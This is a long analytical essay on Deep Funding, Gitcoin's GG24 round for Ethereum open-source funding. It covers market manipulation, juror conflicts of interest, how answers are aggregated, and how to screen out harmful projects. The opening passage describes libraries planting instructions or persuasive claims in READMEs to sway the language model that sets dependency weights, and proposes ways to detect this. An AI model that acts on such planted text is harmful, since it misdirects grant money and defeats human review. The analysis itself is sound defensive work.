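A library would gain little by manipulating its weight in a single project. At go-ethereum's early price and an originality score of 0.8, its dependencies share $2,170, so a library that tricked the AI into raising its weight from 1% to 20% would gain about $412. But the same README would be used in comparisons for every project that depends on the library, so one instruction in it could increase the library's funding from many projects.

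Subtler persuasion is harder to deal with. A README that calls its library "essential to Ethereum's security" contains no command for a filter to catch, yet it might still sway a language model. *Why ‘info finance’ is the future, not ‘AI governance,’ per Vitalik Buterin*, an article from the crypto news site AMBCrypto, quotes a follow-up in which Buterin said that jailbreaking is "not a binary" and compared milder versions to wearing a suit to look trustworthy while defrauding people.

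Buterin wants human jurors to make the final judgment with help from language models. That works only if the jurors' models haven't read the same planted text. The organisers could test for the effect of planted text by rerunning the comparisons without the READMEs and having a person look at any library whose weight falls sharply.

### Buying one's own tokens

In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the operators argue that projects' attempts to game the market make it "more resilient", because the manipulator's losses become other traders' profits. Their example is a seed project that wants to pass no funding on to its dependencies. It buys its own UP token, a bet on a high originality score, until the price implies a score of 100%. Jurors then judge the true score to be 80%. Each UP token pays 80 cents, so the project loses up to 20 cents on each one it bought for more than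 that. Each DOWN token pays 20 cents, so anyone who bought one for less makes a profit.

This is a real cost, and the operators point out that a project caught faking supporters in quadratic funding loses only its reputation. But the example leaves out the grant. Suppose the project is go-ethereum, with $10,850 to divide at its early price. Raising its originality score from 80% to 100% would let it keep the $2,170 meant for its dependencies. If it paid nearly full price for UP tokens that can pay at most $1,000, the possible results are:

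| Outcome | Trading result | Extra grant | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors don't score the project, so the bet is void | $0 | $2,170 | +$2,170 |
| Jurors score it, but the market price still sets the grant | −$200 | $2,170 | +$1,970 |
| Jurors score it, and their score replaces the price | −$200 | $0 | −$200 |

If only the first and last outcomes were possible, the project would gain on average unless the chance of a check was above 92%. The operators' 50 originality judgments could cover at most about half of the 98 projects.

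A project could also push the price only to 88%, which would look much less suspicious. It would risk $80 to gain $868, nearly the same ratio as before.

The market for seed projects is just as vulnerable. Suppose a project's token trades at 1 cent, the value the jury will later give it, and the project buys enough to push the price to 2 cents. If a simple market maker holds $300 in cash behind each token (roughly the planned $30,000 split across 98 projects), this costs about $124. The project receives tokens worth $88 at the jury's value, so it loses $36. Its share of the pot rises by $3,500, of which it keeps $2,800 if its originality score is 0.8.

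The $36 does go to other traders, as the operators claim. But the extra $3,500 comes from the other projects in the round, and they receive no compensation.

Other traders could push the price back down before the round closes, and the project would have to buy again. At $36 a time, it would have to do so more than 75 times before its losses exceeded the extra grant. A trader who holds none of the project's tokens also has to buy a full set for $1 before selling one. Selling it for 2 cents instead of 1 earns 1% on money that stays locked up until settlement, unless the trader can sell the other 97 tokens too.

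GG24's market seems to have had far too little trading for the operators' claim to hold. The claim would hold in a busy market, where traders with plenty of cash would sell the project as many overpriced tokens as it was willing to buy.

### Late trades and manual overrides

In his notes on Deep Funding, Gasquez warns that projects may have an incentive to game the market at the last minute, and that the larger grant may make it worthwhile. Other traders can't push a price back down after the market closes.

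Prediction markets offer some evidence of this. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes a study of about 16,000 five-minute Bitcoin price bets on Polymarket, a large prediction market. The researchers found repeated bursts of Bitcoin trading on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before the bets settled. They estimated that the design of these bets moved $1.28 million from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders over two months.

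*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), which is probably the same research, models how this happens. Someone who has bet on an asset's price trades the asset itself to make the bet pay off, at the expense of people who trade for other reasons.

In Deep Funding, by contrast, a late trade can't change the jury's answers, so the manipulator would normally lose on the tokens. But in both cases the trader has a second stake that can be worth more than the trading loss, a grant in Deep Funding and a bet in the other case.

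Averaging the price over time would help. If the grant depended on the average over the last 30 days, doubling a 1-cent price on the final day would add about $117 to the project's share instead of $3,500. To get the full amount, the project would have to keep the price up for a month while other traders bet against it.

GG24 relies on human intervention instead. Gitcoin's page on the round gives the example of models that assign zero to every repository except one. When someone suspects manipulation, a person's judgment may replace the market weights, but the page first names an evaluator as that person and later names the round operator. The difference matters because the operators have their own repository in the round.

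Predictions made before trading begins could help operators decide when to step in. Gitcoin recommends, in its retrospective on GG23, investigating any project that receives far more than the models predicted. It also suggests keeping the winning model's list as a fallback, so that attackers know their efforts may be wasted. But it admits that nobody has worked out how to keep operators from choosing whichever list favours their associates. A trader may also have information that was missing from the models, so an unexpected price is a better reason to ask the jury for a judgment than to replace the price automatically.

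### Paying people to report manipulation

Buterin has proposed a challenge procedure for cases like these. Anyone may flag a suspected case, and the jury then has to judge it. The person who flagged it is paid if the jury agrees and fined if it doesn't.

If *p* is the chance of being proved right, *R* the reward, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of preparing the case, flagging pays on average when

*p* > (*F* + *c*) / (*R* + *F*)

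If preparing a case takes $50 worth of time, the results are:

| Reward | Fine | Chance of being right needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $100 | 25% |
| $500 | $500 | 55% |
| $100 | $100 | 75% |

The first row would bring in many speculative claims, and GG24 has few jurors to handle them. The last row would discourage all but the safest claims.

Jurors can also be wrong. The best estimate of a single juror's accuracy in comparing seed projects is 76%. If one juror judged flagged cases with that accuracy, someone certain of being right would gain only $2 on average with a $100 reward and a $100 fine. A majority vote of five such jurors would be right about 90% of the time, raising the average gain to $30. Jurors would probably agree more often about obvious manipulation than about which of two good projects matters more.

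The reward could be a share of the money that a successful challenge recovers. At 10%, exposing the $3,500 manipulation above would earn $350. But the average dependency in the round may receive only about $24, so nobody would bother to challenge its weight. The reward would also have to be smaller than the manipulator's penalty, or a project could break the rules and have a friend report it to collect the reward.

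The paid jury reviews that Yeung and colleagues propose offer a weaker incentive. In the seed-project example, betting against the manipulated price would earn about $36, probably too little to pay for a review. Buterin's reward doesn't depend on trading volume, so it better suits a market with little trading. Neither the operators' update nor Gitcoin's page on GG24 offers such a reward.

### Maintainers on the jury

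In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg proposes requiring every seed project to supply a juror before it can be paid. He considers this fair because the projects benefit from the round, but the maintainers' answers would affect their own funding.

With 98 jurors making ten comparisons each, the average project would appear in 20 comparisons. Verdict lets jurors choose three of the ten repositories they judge, so a maintainer could include their own project and would compare it about twice. Suppose the maintainer overstates its value fivefold both times, and the other 18 answers about it agree with each other. Under squared error, its weight would rise by about 17% if the other projects' weights stayed the same. For a project with 1% of the pot, that is about $600.

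If the maintainer exaggerated a hundredfold instead, the increase would be 58%. Huber loss with a threshold of 1 would limit the increase to about 12% in either case. In GG24, the exaggeration would affect the grant only if traders expected it, but the maintainer would know about it first and could trade on it.

The app could leave out any pair that includes the juror's own project, but jurors could still mark down a competitor, and the round would lose some of the knowledge Niemerg wants maintainers to bring. As a compromise, maintainers could write a factual note about their project for other jurors to read and check.

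Originality scores involve a more direct conflict of interest. At go-ethereum's early price, raising its score by 0.1 would let it keep another $1,085. Verdict chooses three projects at random for each juror to score, so a maintainer on the jury has only about a 3% chance of getting their own project, and the app could easily prevent this.

The conflict is usually milder for dependencies, but a team that also maintains some of the libraries could keep the money by giving those libraries most of the credit. The shared-developer signal that Anas found so useful could then reward favouritism as well as importance. Before accepting a maintainer's table, the organisers could check who maintains the highest-weighted libraries and ask an outsider to review any that belong to the maintainer's own team.

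Compulsory jury service also conflicts with one of Gasquez's aims for Deep Funding, that projects should be able to receive money without taking part. Some maintainers would probably rush through the questions just to qualify. The committee could reject their answers, but its three members would then have to decide whether the project had still met the requirement, giving them a say in which projects get paid.

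## Which values the jury's answers can carry

Suppose 60% of Ethereum's nodes run client program A and 20% run client program B. One juror goes by these figures and says A is worth 3 times as much as B. Another accepts the figures but says B is worth twice as much as A, because a network that relies too heavily on one program can fail if that program does. A third has never seen the figures but also says A is worth 3 times as much, because they respect how difficult it was to build.

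A multiplier can therefore be based on facts about usage, a judgment of importance (such as how hard a project would be to replace), or values such as decentralisation or fairness to small projects. Most answers probably mix these. The first and third jurors look identical in the data, though they might disagree about many other pairs. Jurors explain their choices in writing, but the scoring formulas use only the number.

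Better data would correct a juror who has the usage figures wrong. It wouldn't move the second juror, who already knows them.

Buterin distinguishes the technical task of judging how well something serves a given goal from tasks that involve values, such as applying a community's rules. For the technical task, jurors mainly need expertise, and disagreement suggests that someone has made a mistake. When a task involves values, it matters more whether the jurors resemble the community, and they can disagree without any of them being wrong.

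Yeung and colleagues mostly treat the task of Deep Funding's jury as technical, because they assume a true weight lies behind its noisy answers. On that view, the second juror's concern for decentralisation is noise if few other jurors share it, and the market should smooth it out. If most jurors share it, it may count as bias, which the organisers hope to keep out of the prices by hiding who the jurors are. Yet the same proposal says these markets, unlike ordinary prediction markets, depend on "subjective assessment by jurors". If part of the disagreement is about values, there may be no true weight for the market to find.

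### Who makes the value choices

| Choice | Who made it in GG24 | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal named in the question | Organisers | Whose benefit counts |
| Who answers | Organisers, mostly through personal invitations | Which priorities the jury brings |
| Whether to ask for a multiplier | Organisers | Whether strong preferences count for more |
| How much more valuable A is than B | Jurors | The relative weights of listed projects |
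| How to merge the answers | Organisers | How far a minority can move the result |
| Which answers to accept | A committee of three | Which reasons count as good ones |
| How weights become money | Organisers | How unequal the grants are |

Jurors make only one of these seven choices, though it gives them more freedom than the table suggests. Each juror can take "Ethereum's success" to mean more users, a higher price for its currency, or a network that no government can shut down. The organisers could instead ask which project has done more to keep Ethereum decentralised. That would make the answers easier to compare, but the organisers would be choosing the value themselves. With a vague question, the jurors choose the value, and nobody can tell afterwards which one they chose.

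dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, in *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, ask whose preferences a grant programme should reflect. One commenter on their research agenda wants every programme to agree on its mandate before it decides how to allocate anything. Another asks who "the public" is, since protocol engineers and mutual-aid organisers use the word differently. For Deep Funding, a mandate of a few sentences would at least tell jurors which meaning of success to apply.

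Jurors have more direct control over originality scores. A team that has spent ten years maintaining old code could score 0.9 if it relies little on outside libraries, so *The Legitimacy Engine*, an essay by a participant in Deep Funding, misreads these scores when it criticises them for treating novelty as more valuable than maintenance. Jurors still have to decide how much a team owes to the people who wrote the libraries it builds on, which can't be settled with usage figures.

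### When the jury splits in half

Suppose half the jurors rate project A as 9 times as valuable as project B, and the other half rate them the reverse. Under squared error on log-ratios, a fitted ratio of 1 gives an error of (log 9)², or 4.83, for every juror, and any other ratio raises the average error. The fitted ratio is therefore 1, although no juror thinks the two projects are equally valuable.

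A jury that unanimously considered A and B equal would also produce a ratio of 1, but with a penalty of zero. The two juries would lead to the same grants, since the leftover penalty is the only sign of the disagreement and doesn't affect the payout.

With two projects, the result is a reasonable compromise. If each half of the jury divided half of a $100,000 pot by its own ratio, A and B would get $50,000 each, the same as under the fitted ratio. Adding a third project changes this. Suppose both halves place C midway between the other two, at 3 times the project they value least and a third of the one they value most. With a pot of $130,000, the splits are:

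| Who divides the money | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the jury alone | $90,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Second half alone | $10,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Each half divides half the pot | $50,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| One list fitted to all the answers | $43,333 | $43,333 | $43,333 |

Every juror's answers imply a $30,000 grant for C, but the fitted list gives it $43,333, about 44% more, because the jurors disagree about A and B. The formula averages ratios instead of dollar amounts. Half the jury's answers make C's grant three times A's, and the other half's make it a third of A's. These ratios average to 1 on a logarithmic scale, so the fitted list gives C the same amount as A.

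Huber loss handles an even split worse than squared error does. If the threshold is 1 and the jury compares only A and B, every ratio between 3.3 to 1 for A and 3.3 to 1 for B fits equally well, so the software's arbitrary choice among them would decide the grants. If 101 jurors split 51 to 50 for A, the best fit puts A at about 3.4 times B and gives it 77% of the money. If one of the 51 switched sides, A would get 23%, so one person would move about $54,000 of a $100,000 pot, compared with about $1,100 under squared error. Comparisons with other projects would usually narrow the range, but a jury divided over values may be divided on those too.

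dwddao and colleagues cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting systems, as a reason why every allocation rule has to give up something desirable. Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, and multipliers supply more than a ranking. If every juror compares every pair consistently, squared error sets the ratio of A to B at the geometric mean of the jurors' ratios, whatever they think of C. This satisfies Arrow's conditions, but only by assuming that one juror's 9 means the same as another's. Deep Funding's jurors have used the scale so differently that the assumption is hard to defend.

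### One list or several

Gasquez suggests keeping the disagreement visible. Developers, funders and users would each maintain their own weights on the same dependency graph. Communities could also score projects by different criteria, such as security, innovation or stability. A funder would then combine the lists or choose one, and the curators of the chosen list would earn a percentage of the money.

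Buterin made related comments in March 2026, when, according to Live Bitcoin News, he advised Mehta to keep refining the experiment but rethink how it fits "chaotic era needs", and linked to his thread about democratic systems. Separate lists would partly meet his objection that the design assumes broad agreement on one mechanism, because funders could share the graph and the jury app without agreeing on the weights.

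In the discussion of Gitcoin's review of the GG23 challenge, one reply takes up the "chaotic era" idea. A programme would generate several allocation lists and let funders choose among them centrally, instead of committing to a single principle of justice. The review argues that decision-makers could then pick the list that best matches their preferences instead of having to accept the average of the jurors' votes.

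Letting funders choose among five lists of weights solves one problem but gives up much of what made Deep Funding attractive. When a rule picks the winning weights, a funder has little room to favour friends, but a funder who sees the grants each list would produce can pick the one that favours a friend's project. It would help if funders committed to a list before anyone calculated the grants, and if each directed only their own contribution. A donor who cares most about security could then back the security list without affecting other donors' money.

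Separate lists also need more jurors. The roughly 200 comparisons of seed projects reported in GG24 would give three groups about 67 each, too few to link all 98 projects. Gasquez mentions a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model to account for jurors' biases. The same approach could use the whole dataset to estimate the views all groups share, then adjust each group's weights only where its own answers support a difference. With so few answers, the estimated differences would be rough, but they could show whether developers and users disagree enough to justify separate lists.

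### How unequal should the grants be?

In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the GG24 operators write that the top project gets about 100 times as much as the bottom one. At the early market prices, the bottom project would get about $115. The operators call this gap "a good thing" because a few public goods probably deliver most of the impact, as they believe happens with private goods. They call the tendency of simple choices to produce flatter results "egalitarian bias". Buterin also praised Deep Funding for being meritocratic and not over-egalitarian.

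Calling it a bias assumes that flat grants are a mistake, and they can be. According to dwddao and colleagues, the 24 voters in the first round of Optimism's programme for rewarding past work couldn't tell how much impact different projects had had. Equal grants in such a case may reflect only the voters' ignorance.

Flat grants can also come from using the median of people's proposals, which protects against conflicts of interest. If five people propose grants for a project and one of them works on it, the median limits how much that person can gain by exaggerating. But dwddao and colleagues report that median voting at Optimism gave the top 1% of projects only 6 times the median grant. Averages preserve more information about large differences but are easier to manipulate.

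Some people want grants to be more equal, or want money to follow the number of people who care about a project. Quadratic funding is designed to reward breadth of support, and people who think a community should decide what it needs will see that as a strength. The operators partly agree. Their comparison of the two methods assigns quadratic funding the job of discovering new projects, and Deep Funding the job of dividing money among established ones. Gitcoin gave quadratic funding $200,000 and Deep Funding $350,000. Jurors had no say in that split, which was itself a choice about how much breadth of support should count.

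The organisers could move much of the dispute from the jury's answers to the formula that sets payments. Jurors estimate how valuable the projects have been, and the organisers then pay in proportion. But a project can be 100 times as valuable as another without needing 100 times the money. Gasquez describes the step from weights to payments as a separate mechanism that organisers can change on its own. If they paid by the square root of the weights, projects with values of 100 and 1 would receive about $91,800 and $9,200 of a $101,000 fund, instead of $100,000 and $1,000. That would again encourage teams to split their repositories, so the organisers would need to group related ones. Paying this way would still be more honest than flattening the results through the voting format, because everyone could see who had chosen how equal the grants should be.

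### The jury's authority

*The Legitimacy Engine* argues that choosing what to fund is a political decision and that Deep Funding presents it as a technical one. The models apply the jurors' values to thousands of projects. The essay objects that the organisers' criteria for choosing the 2025 jurors were opaque and favoured insiders. Experts who agreed to serve may also have differed from those who declined, but the published data cover only those who served. The essay adds that 64.5% of comparisons were each judged by only one juror, whose values had to represent the whole community's.

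GG24 opened the jury to anyone with an ENS name, but few people finished without a personal invitation. dwddao and colleagues also say that expert evaluation concentrates power and lacks a democratic mandate, which open access wouldn't solve. They don't think popular voting is clearly better, because most voters have little reason to study the projects.

The organisers can reply that credible neutrality requires public rules that favour nobody, but not a representative jury. The operators compare a funding mechanism to an election, whose result citizens generally accept even if they dislike the winner. The source of the money also matters, because Buterin pledged half of the GG24 pool and a donor needs no mandate to give his own money to projects that experts recommend.

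The reply works better for a private donation than for a mechanism presented as speaking for Ethereum. Voters in an election also know who is entitled to vote, and officials can't discard a ballot because they find the voter's reasons weak, whereas the GG24 committee can do roughly that. Readers can use public scoring rules to check whether the organisers treated every project alike under a goal, but not whether the community wanted that goal.

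The essay proposes choosing the goal separately. Organisers would choose 30 to 50 people by lot, pay them, and have experts with opposing views brief them. The group would debate a few principles, such as how to weigh maintenance against innovation and whether the region a project comes from should matter. It would then publish a statement that everyone who evaluates projects must follow. Deep Funding could adopt this without changing its scoring, and its jurors would come closer to the technical role Buterin describes.

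Drawing lots requires a list of members, and Ethereum has none. One person can hold many ENS names, and most people who use the network have never registered one. The essay proposes balancing the group among developers, researchers, end users and people from different regions, but someone has to choose those categories and set the number of seats for each. The essay acknowledges that this is unresolved, and that educated and articulate people tend to dominate citizens' assemblies.

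The rest of its plan would also leave most decisions to machines. In its main example, a developer's AI agent evaluates 847 applications. She reviews the top 20 recommendations, overrides two and approves everything else. It isn't clear that this gives people more control than a jury's spot checks do, although the developer can read the agent's reasons for each recommendation.

A smaller reform would suit the next round better. The organisers could publish two or three draft versions of the jury's question, explain which projects each is likely to favour, and let maintainers and users comment before choosing one. The organisers would still make the choice, but people could object before it affected anyone's grant.

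## Keeping harmful projects from being funded

A community may want to exclude some projects from funding. It might decide, for example, to fund nothing built to injure people, however good the code is and however many other projects use it. Deep Funding's jurors can express a low opinion of a project by giving a large multiplier to its rival, but they can't exclude it.

### Why a comparison can't produce a zero

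Suppose one repository contains targeting software for armed drones, and a juror wants it to get nothing. The juror compares it with a project that has 20% of the credit and enters 1,024 in that project's favor, the largest multiplier the trial run's voting tool accepted. If the final weights match that answer, the drone software has a weight of about 0.0002 and still receives about $34 of the original $170,000.

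A larger multiplier would shrink the payment, but no finite one would eliminate it. The juror can't enter a ratio of 0 either, because the scoring formula uses logarithms and log 0 is undefined. A weight's logarithm falls without limit as the weight approaches 0, so a model that gave the drone software nothing would get an infinite penalty as soon as any juror compared that repository with another. In the trial run's contest, this penalty would have put the only model that complied with the prohibition in last place.

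Other jurors can also dilute the objection. Suppose two of them think only about usefulness and rate the two projects as equal. Under squared error, combining the three answers gives the drone software about a tenth as much as the other project. Under Huber loss with a threshold of 1, it gets 61% as much, because Huber loss gives less weight to extreme answers and the objection is the extreme answer here.

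The organisers could fix this with a separate step after calculating the weights. They would set the excluded project's weight to 0 and divide every other weight by 1 minus the weight they removed. If the drone software had a weight of 0.02, a project with 0.049 would rise to 0.05. The ratios between the remaining projects would stay the same. The organisers would still need to know which projects to remove.

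### The chance of finding a harmful repository

Suppose 3 of 5,000 repositories are harmful, and the jury makes 600 random comparisons of two repositories each. The chance that a single comparison includes none of the three is

(4,997/5,000) × (4,996/4,999) ≈ 0.9988

so the chance that at least one of them appears somewhere in the 600 is 1 − 0.9988⁶⁰⁰, or about 51%. Raising it to 95% takes about 2,500 comparisons.

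Random comparisons are an inefficient way to search. Those 2,500 comparisons can include 5,000 repositories, so with the same effort the organisers could show jurors every repository once and be sure to include all three.

Seeing one harmful repository also doesn't stop payments to the others. Any particular repository has a 21% chance of appearing in 600 comparisons, and the chance that all three harmful ones appear is about 1%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 10,000 comparisons.

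The juror must also recognise the harm. A repository's name and description may suggest an ordinary navigation library, and a juror judging its value to Ethereum has little reason to look further. If jurors notice the problem half the time, there is only a 30% chance that 600 comparisons will expose any of the three harmful projects. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 5,000 comparisons.

The 98 seed projects are much easier to cover than the thousands of dependencies. If GG24's 200 or so comparisons used random pairs, each seed project would appear about four times on average, and probably only one or two would never appear. Verdict steers jurors towards leading projects, so coverage of minor ones is worse than this, but the organisers could read all 98.

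### Payment through another project

Keeping a repository off the seed list doesn't keep it from being paid, because it can still receive money as a dependency. Suppose the drone team also publishes its route-planning code in the same repository, and ten seed projects use it. If each has a weight of 0.01 and an originality score of 0.8, and gives the repository 5% of its dependency credit, the repository's total share is

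10 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001

or $350 from a $350,000 pot. A maintainer who objects could presumably enter a zero in their own dependency table, but the other nine projects would still pay it $315. The organisers therefore have to remove the repository from every dependency list and rescale what remains on each.

A team could also spend the grant for an acceptable repository on another of its projects that the organisers had excluded, and the dependency graph would not show it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has a similar problem with companies' subsidiaries. The Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) address this by covering companies that make certain weapons themselves or "through entities they control".

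The same guidelines cover makers of "key components" for those weapons. Deep Funding would need to be careful about copying this rule, because drone software probably uses the same compression and networking libraries as other software. Banning all of its dependencies would exclude some of the most widely used code in the graph. A narrower rule could cover only components written for a weapon.

### Can spot checks deter people?

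Checks don't have to find every violation if the risk of being caught stops people from trying. Suppose a maintainer lies about what a project is for. The organisers detect the lie with probability *p*, in which case the maintainer loses the grant and pays a penalty *F*. Otherwise, the maintainer gains *G*. Cheating doesn't pay when

*pF* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*

If *p* is 5%, the penalty has to be at least 19 times the gain, or $38,000 for a $2,000 grant. If *p* is 21%, the chance that one repository appears at least once in 600 comparisons, the penalty still has to be 3.7 times the gain.

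Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this problem for welfare claims and loans, where an agency can audit only some applicants. They assume the penalty, including any repayment, is at least as large as the payment, because otherwise people would cheat even if they knew an audit was coming. One of their examples is China's fine for unlicensed exports, which is five to ten times the illicit turnover. In their model, a tenfold fine deters cheating if the chance of an audit is at least 10%, and a fivefold fine does if the chance is at least 20%.

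Deep Funding has not published a fine for harmful projects. If the worst outcome is losing the grant, the fine *F* is 0, and a maintainer gains on average from cheating unless detection is certain. Most dependencies also enter the round without an application, so their maintainers have made no false statement that the organisers could punish.

An entry bond could serve as the penalty. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) analyses how to combine punishments with a limited number of inspections, using the example of a hospital checking whether employees snoop on patients' records. The hospital announces its inspection probabilities and punishment in advance, and the employee then chooses the most rewarding violation. In the best plan, every other violation gets either no inspections or just enough to make it no more tempting than the one the employee chose.

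For Deep Funding, this means checking large grants more often. Rearranging the earlier condition gives

*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *F*)

Suppose every repository puts up a $1,000 bond and every seed project has an originality score of 0.8. The average seed project would keep about $2,860, so deterring a violation would take a 74% chance of a check. The average dependency would get $24, so a 2.3% chance would be enough. The whole round would need at most about 140 checks, if each check reliably recognises a violation. Without a penalty, the organisers would have to check all 3,000 or so repositories.

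Few maintainers would put up $1,000 to collect $24, though. Blocki and colleagues also point out that punishment harms the organisation imposing it. Heavy fines could make hospital staff fearful and less productive, and could easily drive away volunteer programmers.

A ban from future rounds may be more practical. Maintainers would sign a short declaration when they claim their money, and anyone who lied would lose later grants. If a maintainer expects ten more grants of the same size, *F* is 10*G*, and a 9% chance of a check is enough to deter lying, or about 270 checks across the round. The threat is weaker if maintainers doubt there will be ten more rounds, or if a banned maintainer can return under another name.

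The rules could instead penalise model builders by disqualifying any model that gave money to even one banned project. With the 30% chance of discovery above, a builder who expected to win $1,000 and hadn't screened the 5,000 repositories would lose $300 on average. A rough screening would probably cost much less, judging by the $10 to $15 that Niemerg's AI filter cost. Builders might then give a zero to any project that seemed even slightly doubtful, so the rules would also have to penalise wrongful exclusions.

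Two later extensions of the audit model suggest how to organise the checks. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for several inspectors who can each check only some targets, which would suit a jury of specialists. In *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), the auditor can randomise the order in which it checks different types of alert, and limits how much of its budget each type can use. If Deep Funding's reviewers always checked categories in the same order, people could safely hide a harmful project in the last one.

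### What the pilots excluded

The trial run drew on three established groups, and GG24 screened out apps and inactive repositories. *Gitcoin OSS Domain* also describes a plan to limit the round to projects that were useful to Ethereum's base layer and had an open-source licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. None of these rules excludes a project for being harmful, and the published jury questions cover only value and originality. The pilots therefore provide no evidence on whether a jury can enforce a prohibition.

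The licence requirement could even work against efforts to keep out harmful projects. The Open Source Initiative approves only licences that let people use the software for any purpose, so a developer whose licence prohibited military use would have been ineligible, while one who welcomed military use could have qualified.

The same proposal did include ethical standards for the quadratic funding round that ran alongside Deep Funding. They prohibit hateful content, fraud, and "any content that could harm users or lead to unintended consequences". The list comes almost word for word from Gitcoin's general eligibility criteria for an earlier programme, which were meant to apply to all participating projects. But Gitcoin's summary of the requirements shared by all GG24 rounds lists only open-source work, active development, a verifiable team and relevance to the round's subject. It isn't clear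 whether anyone applied the older standards to Deep Funding.

The rules would be hard to apply anyway. Nearly any program can have unintended consequences, so a literal reading would exclude almost everything. The rule about harm to users doesn't cover people whom the users might harm, so it could allow drone software that is safe for its operator but dangerous to others.

### What Norway's fund shows

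Norway's fund has far more experience with exclusions. An independent Council on Ethics used to recommend which companies to exclude, and the central bank made the final decision. According to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*, the fund held shares in 7,201 companies at the end of that year and had excluded 115 on the council's recommendation. The bank had excluded another 65 over coal on its own initiative.

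The council finds companies to assess through outside services that monitor the whole portfolio for warning signs, and through its own reviews of risky industries, such as casinos for money laundering. It assesses every company suspected of making a prohibited product. Bad conduct is more common and more varied, so for conduct it concentrates on the cases where it sees the greatest risk. In 2025, it assessed 363 companies, about 5% of the portfolio. A random sample of that size would have missed most of the serious cases.

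Careful investigation is expensive. The council had nine staff and a budget of 20.3 million kroner, or about 56,000 kroner (roughly €4,800) for each company it assessed. That is more than most GG24 projects can expect to receive. Deep Funding could afford the initial monitoring, but not many investigations this thorough.

The guidelines set numerical thresholds where possible. A mining company or power producer falls under the coal rule if, for example, it gets at least 30% of its income from coal burned for energy. Conduct is harder to define, and the council has to decide whether there is an "unacceptable risk" that a company contributes to serious abuses.

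Dual-use products make this especially difficult. In 2025, the council recommended excluding a US company whose bulldozers had been modified for military use and used to destroy Palestinian property illegally. A rule against things built to injure people wouldn't cover an ordinary bulldozer, but a rule against anything that people use to cause harm could cover most of the software in Deep Funding's graph. The expert committee that laid the groundwork for Norway's guidelines instead required that the harm be reasonably foreseeable and that the company's operations have a systematic or causal link to it. A similar test would exclude a library written for weapons but not a general-purpose one that a weapons developer happens to use.

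Privacy tools would remain hard to judge. Gitcoin's quadratic funding round invited work on privacy pools, which hide who paid whom. These pools can protect someone from a stalker, but they can also help a thief launder money. Both uses are foreseeable, so jurors who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether to fund them.

The bulldozer case also shows how political pressure can weaken an exclusion rule. The Trump administration protested after the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, and a few weeks later Norway's parliament paused all new exclusions. *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* (MyJoyOnline) reports that the government denied acting out of fear of upsetting the United States. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg said civil and military products had become difficult to tell apart. According to IPE, another reason was that the old rules might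 have forced the fund to sell some of its largest technology holdings.

In October 2026, a government commission proposed letting the fund invest in nuclear-weapons companies from allied countries that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran* reports that the finance ministry should present its own proposals in spring 2027. The commission also proposed ending the council's right to recommend exclusions. ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026) reports that the council's chair has said he will resign if that happens.

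Deep Funding could face the same pressure if a ban applied to software that Ethereum couldn't easily replace. The organisers would find it easier to resist if they had set the rule before anyone knew which projects it would affect.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility gate | About 16 hours to read 98 seed projects for ten minutes each | Dependencies don't apply, so they never reach the gate |
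| Veto list | Writing and updating the list | It misses new projects and renamed copies |
| Yes-or-no question for jurors | A few seconds per project shown | Jurors see few dependencies and may disagree about harm |
| Sampling aimed at risk | An AI filter, then a human check of what it finds | The filter misses harms its author didn't foresee |
| Flagging by outsiders | Jury time for each complaint | Few people will investigate a $24 payment, and rivals may make false claims |
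| Human review of large payments | A few days' work at the end | Small payments go through |

The yes-or-no question is the easiest to add. Jurors could answer it below each comparison in Verdict, marking whether either project breaks the exclusion rule. The organisers would then have to decide how many objections are enough to exclude a project. Suppose five jurors see each of 3,000 repositories, and each juror has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to an acceptable one. If one objection were enough, the organisers would wrongly remove about 680 repositories. If three objections were required, they would wrongly remove three or four.

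Requiring three objections also lets more harmful projects through. If 60% of jurors would recognise a harmful project, at least one of the five will object 99% of the time, but three or more will do so only 68% of the time. It would be better if one objection triggered a closer look and a larger panel made the decision.

Norway's figures support treating an objection as a reason to investigate. Of the 261 new cases the council took up in 2025, it closed 174 without recommending action or passing information to the bank. The council also doesn't simply adopt campaigners' lists of companies, because the lists' criteria often differ from the fund's and it can't always verify the claims. A veto list for software should therefore give a reason for each entry, and maintainers should be able to reply before the organisers add their project and appeal if circumstances change.

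Reviewers could find harmful dependencies much more effectively by focusing on the repositories that seem riskiest. Suppose three of 5,000 repositories are harmful, and an AI filter selects 250 for human review, with an 80% chance of selecting each harmful one. The reviewers would then have a 99% chance of seeing at least one harmful repository, compared with 14% if they checked 250 at random. They should still check some repositories at random to find out what the filter misses.

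Reviewing volatile or suspicious prices, as Yeung and colleagues propose, wouldn't help much here, because a harmful library can have a small weight and a stable price.

For the next round, the organisers could read all the seed projects, including those carried over from earlier rounds, and use an AI filter to choose which dependencies people should check. If the filter picked 5% of about 2,900 dependencies, reviewing the seed projects and the selected dependencies would take about 40 hours at ten minutes per repository. The organisers would then remove any projects confirmed as harmful from every dependency list. *Gitcoin OSS Domain* describes a plan to pay seed projects first and hold back the dependencies' money until a later contest had set their weights. A similar delay would leave time for the checks without holding up the largest grants.

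## What Deep Funding can show about overseeing AI with few human checks

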